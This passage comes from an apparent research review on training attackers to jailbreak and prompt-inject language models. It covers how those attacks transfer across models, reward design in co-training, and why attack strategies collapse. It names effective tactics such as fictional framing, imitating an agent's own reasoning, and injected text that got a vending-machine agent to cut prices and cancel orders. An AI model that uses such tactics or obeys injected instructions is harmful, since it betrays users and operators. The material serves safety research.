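*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the same weakness on a Go program built from a vision transformer, a different kind of network from KataGo's. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against this program when it examined 512 positions per move. After further training against the program, the attacker won 78%, even though the program now examined 65,536 positions per move. The program was therefore already vulnerable, but the attacker needed retraining to exploit it. The retrained attacker used recognisably the same strategy, but with smaller groups of stones and more crowded boards.

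The two Go attackers were equally narrow. The first was overfitted, but the second's single trick worked on programs from several developers.

It isn't clear why so many programs share this weakness. Wang and colleagues think the passing trick worked on KataGo because those games looked nothing like the self-play games it had trained on. Most of the other programs also learned through self-play, so they may all have trained on few games with rings of stones.

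### Attacks written by people

Dziemian and colleagues ran a prompt-injection competition that provides a comparison with attacks that were not evolved. Afterward, they replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models from the competition and two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44–81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models worked again at least half the time when replayed on the same model, so the Opus attacks seem to have lost little effectiveness when used on other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked 25–64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus.

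Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses. That is plausible, but the attacks also had different goals. In the main contest, people beat Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and those were probably among the easier ones. The attacks on weaker models include scenarios where nobody beat Opus. Comparing attacks within the same scenarios would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

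Participants could also move between models and reuse attacks that had worked, so an attack that beat Opus may already have been tried on several other models. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the task as a simulation. Together, they succeeded on nine models and in 21 scenarios. Working this way is more like searching against a population of defenders than against a single one.

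Attacks written by people and evolved attacks transfer in much the same way. The injections that Hofer and colleagues optimised on a small Qwen model also worked on related models, but almost never on GPT-5 or Claude. The strength of the original defender may matter more than whether a person or an algorithm wrote the attack. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red beat models in more of the competition's scenarios than people did, but it wrote new attacks for each model it attacked, so we can learn little about transfer from its lead.

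Some kinds of attack also transfer better than others. Text that imitates the agent's own reasoning had the highest success rate in the competition. In the replays it succeeded 27% of the time, slightly less often than the best strategies, at about 30%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models may expect reasoning in different formats.

### When to expect transfer

Stored attacks are most likely to transfer between models fine-tuned from the same base model. Many strong prompts may still work across separately pretrained models, but the best attack on one will often not be the best on another. A developer who keeps only the top few attacks from each search should therefore expect worse transfer than one who keeps a large collection.

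An attack that beats a well-protected model has a good chance of beating weaker ones if the models rely on similar patterns. But success against weak models, even many of them, is poor evidence that an attack will beat a strong one.

Finally, an attacker that can adapt should succeed against more new models than its stored attacks would. The attacker could be a program that retrains or a person who understands how the attack works.

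## Attackers trained together with a learning language model

Most of the attacks on language models discussed so far came from searches against a fixed defender. In co-evolution, selection still depends only on how the current defender responds, as the argument for overfitting assumes, but that defender keeps changing. The attacker might exploit one quirk after another and forget each one once the defender has patched it, like the predators and prey that kept returning to old strategies. Or the easily patched quirks might run out, so that the attacker has to find weaknesses that training doesn't easily remove and that other models may share.

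To find out whether an attacker has overfit to its defender, researchers have to test it on models it never trained with. Few studies do this, because most researchers want a safer defender and use the attacker only to train it.

### One cycle of co-training

Bullwinkel and colleagues call their method AdvGRPO. In its co-training runs, the attacker is a Qwen2.5 model with 7 or 14 billion parameters, the defender is the 7-billion-parameter version, and GPT-4.1 is the judge. The attacker and defender take turns training, ten steps at a time.

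In the attacker's turn, the defender's weights stay fixed. The attacker receives a harmful goal and writes eight prompts for it, and the defender answers each one. The judge gives every answer three marks from 0 to 10, for how well it addresses the goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack reward is

A = a · (c + d) / 200

An answer with marks of 9, 8 and 6 gives the attacker a reward of 9 × 14 / 200 = 0.63. A refusal gives it almost nothing, because it doesn't address the goal and so its first mark, a, is close to zero. But an answer that is relevant and detailed but harmless, with marks of 9, 0 and 9, still gives about 0.41. The training reward therefore doesn't measure harm alone, so it helps that Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different judge for their final tests.

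The attacker also earns a reward for the prompt itself. The judge checks whether the prompt keeps to the goal, follows the strategy in the attacker's instructions and makes sense. Without this check, the attacker could raise its score by drifting towards easier requests. The program standardises each reward separately within the group of eight attempts before adding them, giving the prompt reward half the weight. If it added the raw rewards first, the one that varied less would have little influence.

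Then the roles switch, and the defender learns while the attacker's weights stay fixed. The defender's reward on harmful goals is 1 − A, so the answer that gave the attacker 0.63 gives the defender 0.37. Half of the defender's tasks are the harmless requests that discourage it from refusing everything, and its reward on those is a · d / 100. A defender that refused everything would average about 0.5, scoring close to 1 on the harmful half and close to 0 on the harmless half. A defender that refused every attack and got marks of 9 and 8 for its answers to harmless requests would average 0.86.

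The attacker needs a head start, so Bullwinkel and colleagues train it alone before they let the defender learn. When both sides start untrained, the defender soon blocks almost every attack, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Neither side then has much to learn from, which is the same disengagement seen in games. With the head start, the attacker does well at first, the defender catches up, and both rewards rise and fall until they settle after about 500 steps.

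Exactly opposed rewards can cause a different problem. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, point out that an attacker who wins whenever the defender answers badly can win by making it produce gibberish. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker wins on a harmful request if the defender complies, and on a harmless one if the defender avoids giving the requested help. Gibberish does neither, so the attacker doesn't win by causing it. AdvGRPO also gives the attacker no reward for gibberish, but it gives the defender full marks for answering a harmful request with gibberish.

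### Attackers trained against a frozen GPT-4.1

AdvGRPO's results on transfer come from a separate experiment without co-training, in which the defender was GPT-4.1 with fixed weights. Some attackers sent a single message, while others sent up to five and read each reply before writing the next. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful goals for which the defender gave a harmful answer, according to a classifier not used in training.

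Bullwinkel and colleagues then ran the trained attackers against three small models from other developers. The attackers' weights stayed frozen, but they wrote new prompts for each defender instead of reusing earlier ones. The results below are for goals from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests that the attackers had not trained on.

| Attacker | GPT-4.1 (home) | Phi-4-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
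|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, conversation | 91.0% | 82.0% | 88.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, conversation | 84.5% | 74.5% | 88.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, one message | 79.5% | 67.5% | 61.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, one message | 69.5% | 64.0% | 55.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning, one message | 71.0% | 72.0% | 62.0% | 49.5% |

Averaged over the three held-out models, the conversational attackers kept 94–95% of the success rate they had on GPT-4.1, and the single-message attackers kept 83–86%. On goals from AdvBench, the source of its training goals, the best attacker did about as well on the held-out models as on GPT-4.1, succeeding 88.3–92.5% of the time compared with 90.0%.

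Conversational attackers may lose less effectiveness against unfamiliar defenders because they can adjust during the conversation. SEMA, an earlier attacker built on the same 14-billion-parameter model, writes all its messages in advance. On HarmBench goals, it trailed the best AdvGRPO attacker by 6.5 percentage points on GPT-4.1 and by 9 to 10.5 points on the held-out models, which is consistent with this explanation. But a conversation also gives the attacker extra chances to succeed, as Rainbow Teaming's four replies per prompt do, and this may account for some of the apparent generality.

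Before any training, the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 60.0% of the time against GPT-4.1 in conversation, using the same instructions. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report its untrained success rate against the three smaller models, so it is unclear how much training helped against models the attacker had not trained against. The gain would be 22 to 28.5 points if the untrained rate was also 60%, but only 2 to 8.5 points if it was 80%.

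Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained no attackers against the smaller models, so the success rates of the transferred attacks can't be compared with those of attackers trained on each model. If the smaller models are easier to attack than GPT-4.1, the drops in the table understate how closely the attackers fitted GPT-4.1. The researchers say they chose GPT-4.1 because training against a relatively strong defender produces attacks that transfer better, which agrees with the replay results for Rainbow Teaming and for human-written attacks.

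Training did at least teach the attackers something that removing their safeguards would not have. A Llama model with its refusals removed succeeded only 14.0% of the time on HarmBench goals when it sent a single message. In conversation, a Qwen2.5 14B model with its safety training undone reached 55.0%, less than the same model with that training intact.

### AdvGRPO's co-trained pairs

The co-training experiment paired a 7-billion- or 14-billion-parameter attacker with a Qwen2.5 7B defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the co-trained defenders on outside material, but never ran the co-trained attackers against a held-out model. The transferable attacks in the paper's abstract therefore did not come from co-training, although a reader could easily assume they did because the abstract mentions them in the same sentence as the co-trained defenders.

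The defenders became much safer. The untrained defender gave harmful answers to 18.8% of HarmBench prompts, compared with 8.1% after training with the smaller attacker and 4.7% after training with the larger one. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the rate fell from 85.9% to 31.7% with the smaller attacker and 21.2% with the larger one. Each figure comes from a single run.

Starting with a trained attacker also made a difference here. In a further comparison over three runs each, defenders gave harmful answers to an average of 21.8% of WildJailbreak prompts when the attacker started out trained and 32.1% when it did not. Without the trained start, the rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 17 percentage points.

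These results show that the attackers were useful opponents, but not whether a defender that kept learning made the attacks more general. The attackers also tended to settle on a few ways of framing a request, mostly as fiction.

### GPT-Red against earlier and later defenders

Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red mainly for prompt injection. Each round of self-play begins with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a chosen defender. The program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a single search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the agent to leak a key. The attacker can try drafts on the defender, see how it responds, and revise them before submitting one final attack.

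An attack that breaks the rules, for instance by editing something an outsider couldn't reach, gets no reward. If the attack is valid, the program inserts it, the defender continues its task, and both sides learn from the result. The attacker succeeds if it achieves its goal, and the defender succeeds if it both resists the attack and finishes the original task. The defender therefore gains nothing by refusing to work, so training doesn't need separate harmless requests to discourage refusal.

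Wallace and colleagues tested whether an attacker trained together with a defender forgets old skills or overfits to the latest defender. They saved versions of both during training and played them against each other, as biologists do with frozen phages and bacteria from different dates. The defender had rules from its developer, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker wrote a lower-priority message to try to make it break them. With few exceptions, later attackers beat every version of the defender more often than earlier attackers did.

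If the attacker had mainly been fitting itself to each defender in turn, its older versions should have kept an advantage against the older defenders. They didn't, which is good evidence against both forgetting and overfitting within a run. Simione and Nolfi's robots, by contrast, made no lasting progress under plain co-evolution.

One possible explanation is that this contest is closer to a transitive game, where whatever beats a strong opponent also beats weaker ones. The order in which the attacks developed fits this explanation. Simple attempts to override the defender's instructions came early, and the defender learned to resist them. More complex attacks, such as text that imitates the defender's own reasoning, appeared only later in training.

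The test appears to come from smaller controlled runs, not from GPT-Red, and covers only one kind of task. Every defender was a version of the same model from the same run, so an attacker could improve against all of them by learning quirks that training never removed. The result is therefore stronger evidence against overfitting to one stage of the defender's training than against overfitting to the model.

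Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a defender that did not learn. They report that these attackers worked mainly against that defender, did worse on held-out ones and were more likely to repeat themselves. This is the most important comparison here, and it favours training against defenders that learn. But they publish no figures for it, so the size of the difference is unknown, as is whether the two kinds of attacker had equal budgets.

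### GPT-Red in new settings

The final GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as OpenAI's recent models used for reinforcement learning. The paper's abstract describes its opponents as a varied population of defenders that learned at the same time, but the account of the final run mentions a suite of past models up to GPT-5.5. Either way, the attacker faced many defenders, so its performance can't show the effect of training against a single defender that kept changing.

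GPT-Red works well in situations it didn't train on. In one exercise, it attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten data-theft scenarios, using what it learned from each attempt in the next. GPT-5.5, with the same tools but without GPT-Red's training, did about as well on the easier scenarios but stopped making progress on the harder ones. In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

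These exercises are better tests of new situations than of new defenders. Wallace and colleagues don't name the model behind the vending machine. Their comparison with human attackers used GPT-5.1 as the defender, which may have been among the past models GPT-Red trained against. GPT-Red can also usually query a defender or a simulation before it commits to an attack, so it can succeed in a new setting even if each finished attack works on only one model. In an early training run, attacks found against one defender often failed on others.

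Wallace and colleagues replayed some stored attacks from the training run on held-out GPT versions, including older models up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. This matches the pattern that attacks made for better-protected models also work on weaker ones. But older models are probably easier for any attacker, and without fresh attacks made for each of them, we can't tell how much less effective the stored attacks were because they were made for a different model.

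### Co-trained attackers on outside models

Other groups have co-trained attackers and defenders on jailbreaks. In Self-RedTeam, the method introduced in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, one model plays both roles. AdvGame, *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) and Lifelong Safety Alignment (2025) each train two separate models. According to Paulus and colleagues, Lifelong Safety Alignment freezes one side while the other trains on its own outputs that pass a filter, and the defender restarts from scratch in each of the two rounds.

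The first three methods differ most in how far they test the attacker:

| Method | Who learns, and against whom | Attacker's test on held-out defenders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model, against itself | None in the main text, which tests only the defender on outside attacks | For Qwen2.5 7B, harmful answers to HarmBench jailbreaks fell from 27.8% to 16.1% |
| AdvGame | Two models, both updated at every step | Only on models with the same base as its own defender | For Qwen, 55.6% and 40.9% on the other models and 11.3% on its own defender |
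| MAGIC | Two models, taking turns | Three models from other developers | 7 to 17 points better than an untrained attacker |

MAGIC comes closest to answering the question. Its attacker and defender are both Qwen2.5 7B models, and training alternates between them every 15 steps. For the transfer test, the attacker rewrote each of 600 harmful requests once, without seeing any replies. Its settings removed randomness, so every defender received essentially the same 600 prompts. In practice the test is a replay, even though a trained attacker wrote the prompts. GPT-4o, which was not the judge during training, decided which attacks succeeded.

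| Tested on | Untrained attacker | Co-trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (the defender before training) | 37.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.8% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 31.3% |
| The co-trained defender | 10.5% | 9.0% |

The co-trained attacker beat the untrained one on every outside model but had no advantage on the defender it had just trained with, which is almost the opposite of overfitting to that defender. It did 1.5 points worse there, but that is only nine prompts out of 600 and could easily be chance. Only the defender had learned to resist this attacker's style. Simione and Nolfi's final predators likewise did worse against prey of their own generation than against much older prey.

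The attacker's largest gain, about 21 points, was on the untrained Qwen model, its first opponent, so some of its skill may be specific to Qwen. It gained about 11, 17 and 7 points on Llama, Mistral and Gemini, but these models also differ in how hard they are to attack, and no attackers were trained against them for comparison.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from co-training. Before co-training, MAGIC's attacker, unlike the untrained one, learned to imitate thousands of rewritten requests in 20 styles, such as role play and appeals to authority. If those styles work on most chatbots, imitation alone might account for much of the transfer. To isolate the effect of a learning defender, the researchers would need to give two copies of the attacker the same imitation training, train one against a frozen defender and the other against a learning defender for the same number of steps,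 and then test both on the same outside models.

Wen and colleagues also played attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved early on, but the defender adapted quickly, and the attacker then had increasing difficulty finding better attacks. Training GPT-Red produced steadier progress, perhaps because the attacker was stronger and could query the defender before committing to an attack.

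AdvGame's attacker was tested against a narrower range of models. Paulus and colleagues let it write ten prompts per HarmBench goal and counted the goal as a success if any prompt worked. It succeeded on 55.6% of goals against the original Qwen2.5 7B, 40.9% against the Self-RedTeam version of that model and 11.3% against its own co-trained defender.

The low rate on its own defender needn't mean that the defender had adapted to this attacker in particular. TAP, a search method that starts afresh on each defender, had rates of 48.8%, 40.3% and 10.0% on the same three models. The two methods' rates rise and fall together, so most of the variation probably reflects how hard each model is to attack. The pattern was less clear in the matching experiment on Llama models, where the co-trained attacker did worse than TAP on all three defenders, and much worse on the Self-RedTeam version (15.9% against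 34.5%). All the defenders in each experiment share a base model, so neither result provides much evidence about transfer to unrelated chatbots.

### Variety without a transfer test

Self-RedTeam offers the best published figures on how a defender that is also learning changes the attacks. It compares an attacker trained in self-play with one trained against a fixed defender, using GPT-4o to sort their attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The fixed-defender attacker also more often produced prompts that no longer had the intent of the original request.

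This supports OpenAI's unpublished observation that attackers trained alone repeat themselves. The Self-RedTeam paper describes the repetition as overfitting to a narrow set of attack patterns, but repetition alone shows only collapse. The variety could also come from weight sharing rather than the moving defender, because the self-play attacker uses the same weights as the defender and so changes whenever the defender learns. Paulus et al. and Wen et al. both object to this sharing, arguing that the two roles pull the weights in opposite directions.

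The paper also proves that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every possible prompt. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero, so at equilibrium its average score can't be below zero. If some prompt produced an unsafe reply, with a score below zero, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, and the game would not be at equilibrium. For a game in which the defender moves second, Wen and colleagues prove a stronger version that covers every reply the defender might give, not just the average.

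The first proof assumes an attacker that can switch to any prompt that would work. The second instead assumes a defender that gives its best reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker would never send. Training guarantees neither, because a trained attacker can use only the prompts it is likely to write, and the defender practises only on those. If the attacker has settled on a few tactics, both sides can stop improving while other kinds of prompts still get harmful answers.

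## How attacks collapse into a few strategies

The last premise left to test in the argument for overfitting is that reward concentrates the search on a few strategies. Several trained attackers did settle on a few. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker, for example, settled on fiction. Recent work explains why this concentration happens and measures its extent. Whether it makes attacks less likely to work on other models is a separate question.

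### Why rewarding only success narrows an attacker

If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, an attacker that always uses one reliable strategy scores as well as one that switches between ten equally reliable ones. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves this for models trained on maths problems with several correct solutions, where the reward has the same form. The objective doesn't favour variety, so how much variety remains depends on the course of training.

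The group-relative update described earlier weights each attempt by its advantage, (r − m) / s, where r is the attempt's reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of rewards in its group. Every success in a group has the same advantage, but a common strategy accounts for more of the successes, so the update reinforces it more in total.

Suppose an attacker writes 16 attempts at one goal. Six present the request as fiction, two ask for a translation and eight ask directly. In this example, fiction and translation always work and direct requests always fail. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages add up to +6 for fiction and +2 for translation.

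Lochab and colleagues' simplified model shows what happens next. It gives each strategy one adjustable score, and a strategy's share of the attempts is proportional to the exponential of its score. Each update adds the strategy's total advantage to its score, multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 0.1, and with each strategy appearing exactly as often as its share implies, the shares change as follows:

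| | Fiction | Translation | Direct request | Ratio of fiction to translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 3.0 |
| After 1 update | 64.4% | 14.4% | 21.2% | 4.5 |
| After 2 updates | 80.1% | 11.8% | 8.0% | 6.8 |
| After 3 updates | 86.9% | 9.3% | 3.9% | 9.4 |

Translation never fails, yet it loses share to fiction after the first update, only because the attacker happened to use fiction more at the start. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a condition for this kind of growth: a strategy gains share among the successful ones only if its share is larger than the sum of all their squared shares. At the start, fiction makes up 75% of the successes and translation 25%, so the sum is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Fiction's share is above that sum and translation's is below it.

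Attacks can collapse into one strategy even when all the strategies start out equally likely. In a toy experiment by Lochab and colleagues, three correct outputs were equally likely at first. Chance made one more common in an early batch, and training amplified the difference until that output dominated. Rare strategies also tend to disappear from the samples. A strategy the attacker uses 1% of the time is missing from about 85% of groups of 16 samples, and the attacker learns nothing about it from those groups. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible, but that may be too strong for an attacker that trains on many goals at once. With 96 goals and 16 samples for each, the same strategy would still appear about 15 times per round.

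Sources disagree on whether a head start is enough for one strategy to take over. According to *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026), group-relative training keeps equally successful outputs in the same proportions on average, and variety disappears only through chance in sampling. This disagreement matters less when some strategies work better than others, as they usually do against a chatbot. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) concludes that a strategy with any relative advantage gains probability until it crowds out the rest.

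Why a strategy wins could affect how well it transfers. If it wins by luck, we have no reason to expect it to fit the training defender better than the strategies that disappeared. But if it wins because it works unusually well on that defender, it is more likely to depend on one of that defender's quirks.

### How much variety training removes

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured the loss of attack diversity in three co-training runs. The attacker was a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The attacker received a reward of 1 if a classifier judged the defender's answer harmful and 0 otherwise. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals, learned from the results, and did the same again. The defender then trained on some of the successful attacks, learning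 to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it had given.

Tava's measure of variety is attack diversity retention (ADR). After every update, the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 goals that it doesn't train on. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each goal b, the average distance between pairs of attacks is d(b, u) after u updates and d(b, 0) before training. Then

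ADR(u) = Σ d(b, u) / Σ d(b, 0)

where both sums run over the same goals. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone. In the second run, for example, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, which gives an ADR of 0.60.

In a fresh sample of attacks after 24 updates, the three runs had ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Meanwhile, the share of goals on which the first attempt worked against the original, untrained defender rose from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%. In two of the runs, variety increased at first, with ADR reaching 1.41 and 1.66 before it fell.

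Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, partly because of the budget. All three runs had just dropped clearly below 0.75, the threshold chosen in advance. Stopping at such a moment tends to make a result look firmer than it is, and the final samples are only a weak check because they came from the same attackers and goals. Attack length also accounts for some of the drop, because the encoder places longer texts closer together and the attacks grew longer during training. Comparing only attacks of similar length gives 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, a smaller drop that no longer clearly exceeds a quarter.

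The collapse was also only partial. Fiction and other hypothetical framings grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, but the runs differed. At the end of the first run, these framings made up 79% of successes, while successes in the third run were still split among four kinds of attack, none above 32%. Other training set-ups may lose less variety. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), successful attacks from the best trained attackers were only slightly less varied than those from the untrained model.

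### A frozen defender and a learning one

The three runs had no comparison without co-training, so they couldn't show whether the changing defender caused the narrowing. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, added this comparison in a new experiment, which had one run with a learning defender, one with a frozen defender, and one with a learning defender and an attacker that learned at half the usual rate. An iteration here is one round of attacks followed by one attacker update.

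| | Learning defender | Frozen defender | Learning defender, slower attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful attacks at iteration 12 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 16.3% |
| Successful attacks at iteration 24 | 83.7% | 67.3% | 53.4% |

At iteration 12, where Tava had originally planned to stop, a learning defender seemed to preserve most of the attacker's variety. By iteration 24, almost all of that benefit had gone. The learning defender had delayed the narrowing by about six iterations but hadn't prevented it. The slower attacker still had nearly all its variety at iteration 12, mainly because it had learned so little. When its success rate later reached 40–60%, its ADR averaged about 0.7.

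In the Self-RedTeam comparison, self-play produced much more varied attacks than training against a fixed defender, but that gap may depend on how long training has run.

Each set-up had only one run, and chance differences between runs were large. The runs with a frozen and a learning defender had identical settings until the first defender update, after iteration 2, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16. The three runs from the first study also had a learning defender, and their ADRs at iteration 12 were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70, so the later learning-defender run's 0.891 was unusually high. Averaging all four learning-defender runs reduces the gap to the frozen run from about 0.40 to 0.27. At iteration 24, the three runs from the first study had ADRs of 0.60–0.64, all above the frozen run's 0.519. A learning defender may therefore preserve a little variety even late in training, but several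 more frozen runs would be needed to tell.

### Six possible causes

Tava considered six explanations for the narrowing and compared each with the training records:

| Possible cause | Main evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The defender learns, so fewer kinds of attack still work | Variety fell sooner when the defender was frozen | Affects the timing but isn't necessary |
| Some attacks work better than others to begin with | Attacks most similar to an earlier success worked 10–15 percentage points more often than others, in every run | Present, but the source is unknown |
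| The reward reinforces whatever succeeds | Successful attacks were less varied than all attacks in each of 72 comparisons | Fits the records, but nobody has tested it directly |
| Each update uses at most 512 attacks | The selected attacks were as varied as the full set | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | The slower attacker made only small updates and still lost 30% of its variety | Ruled out as the main cause |
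| The measure reacts to something else, such as length | Adjusting for length raised ADR by 0.05–0.14 | Explains part of the fall |

The two remaining explanations are compatible, since some attacks succeed more often than others and the reward amplifies the difference. With a learning defender, the most common four-word opening began 7–16% of training attacks in iterations 7–11 and 83–88% in iterations 21–24. Attacks without that opening still succeeded 52% of the time over the last six iterations, compared with 62% for attacks with it. The attacker dropped them anyway because the advantage formula compares each attempt with the rest of its group, so an approach that works half the time gets a negative advantage on average once the others do better. From iteration 17 to 21, attacks without the common opening had negative advantages on average.

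The evidence for amplification is indirect. Tava didn't measure whether an update made particular attacks more likely, and didn't change the reward to see whether variety would survive. In the three earlier runs, kinds of attack that were over-represented among the successes showed little tendency to become more common in the next iteration, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. The correlations were higher in the new runs, at 0.30–0.65. The 72 comparisons come from only three runs, so they are far from independent. Each defender update lasted only about 12 optimisation steps, so a defender that learned faster might have had more effect.

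Whether this is overfitting depends on where the initial edge comes from, which is unknown. It could come from a weakness of Phi-4-mini, a preference of the judge, or something about the attacks that would help them against any chatbot. Tava suggests scoring the same attacks on another defender. If the edge disappears, the reward has been concentrating the attacker on Phi-4-mini's own weaknesses. If it survives, the attacker has been narrowing towards attacks that work more widely, or at least ones that the judge always favours.

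### Varied wording, repeated strategies

Attacks can look varied and still depend on very few ideas. In Tava's second study, attacks for the same goal shared hardly any three-word sequences, and this barely changed during training even as their meanings converged. Similarly, the code of the evolved Core War programs stayed different while their results grew more alike.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in RL-Hammer and PISmith, two methods that train attackers to write prompt injections and include some incentive for varied text. The researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent, then reduced thousands of descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies. A second model graded how well the list explained a separate set of attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If an attacker kept finding new strategies,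 its score should keep rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 against a small Qwen model and 0.35 against a Llama model, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the first few measurements.

PISmith broke 69% of the training tasks on the Qwen model, compared with 33% for RL-Hammer. He et al. suspect that the extra successes came from applying the same few strategies to more tasks. A high success rate is therefore a poor measure of how many different weaknesses an attacker has found.

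### Narrow attacks that transfer and varied ones that don't

Collapse into a few strategies is not strong evidence of overfitting, because narrow attackers sometimes transfer well and varied ones sometimes don't. The second Go attacker, for example, had a single trick, and people used it to beat programs from several developers.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoFiBreak*, provide exceptions to both rules with language models. They took attacks made for Llama 3.1 8B and replayed them unchanged on four other models. Their variety score is also based on distances between texts, after removing the part of each text's encoding that reflects its harmful goal. A score of 0 means that the remaining encodings are all the same. These are the results for four of the attackers, counting one attempt at each of 520 harmful goals:

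| Attacker | Variety | Llama 3.1 8B (home) | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 0.174 | 77.2% | 83.3% | 69.2% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| ADV-LLM | 0.004 | 63.7% | 6.7% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| TROJail | 0.340 | 44.8% | 10.2% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| X-Teaming | 0.209 | 24.2% | 44.2% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 0.8% |

SEMA learned from success alone and produced the least varied attacks of the attackers that send several messages. It still did better on GPT-4.1-mini than on Llama, and nearly as well on Gemini. ADV-LLM's attacks were even less varied. It did almost as well as SEMA on Llama but failed on nearly everything else, so only ADV-LLM looks overfitted.

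TROJail produced the most varied attacks of the four. It beat X-Teaming by about 21 percentage points on Llama but lost to it by 34 on GPT-4.1-mini. A difference in how hard the two models are to attack can't explain both results, so TROJail's attacks seem to fit Llama unusually well, despite their variety.

The four attackers also differ in other ways. TROJail's attacker is a small model with 3 billion parameters, ADV-LLM sends a single message, and X-Teaming prompts existing models instead of training one. The table can therefore show that variety and transfer don't always go together, but it can't isolate the effect of variety. *MJ* (2026) also compared several attackers and found that variety alone doesn't determine how often they succeed.

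### What would show that collapse harms transfer

Collapse makes the outcome on a new model less predictable, even if it has no effect on how well the average attack transfers. In the worked example, the attacker ended up using fiction 87% of the time and translation 9%. Suppose a new defender blocks one of the two, with equal probability. If it blocks translation, 87% of attempts still work, but if it blocks fiction, only 9% do. An attacker that divided the same attempts evenly between the two would succeed 48% of the time in either case, which is also the first attacker's average. Lochab and colleagues prove more generally that if a change disables some of the strategies, spreading attempts evenly preserves the most success in the worst case.

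The risk is realistic because models are vulnerable to different strategies. Song and colleagues sorted their successful attacks into 397 fine-grained strategies and found that GPT-5-mini was most vulnerable to fictional framings, while Claude Opus 4.6 was most vulnerable to requests for step-by-step instructions. An attacker that had narrowed to fiction could appear general when tested on GPT-5-mini and overfitted when tested on Claude Opus 4.6. Using several strategies also helps an attacker that can try again, since only one has to work.

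To find out whether collapse also makes individual attacks more specific to the training defender, a researcher could train two copies of an attacker against the same defender, one only to succeed and the other in a way that also keeps its attacks varied. The researcher would then test both copies on the same held-out models once they succeeded equally often against the training defender. Both copies must train against the same defender because *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) found that transfer depended heavily on which model an attacker had trained against. If the less varied copy did worse on the held-out models, collapse would be the likely reason.

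None of these studies ran that experiment. Song and colleagues came closest by training a version of their attacker for success alone, but they compared it with the other versions only on Llama, the model it had trained against. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* found that rewarding variety made training less stable and sometimes helped on new goals, which is different from helping on new models. Tava tested neither attacker on a held-out defender.

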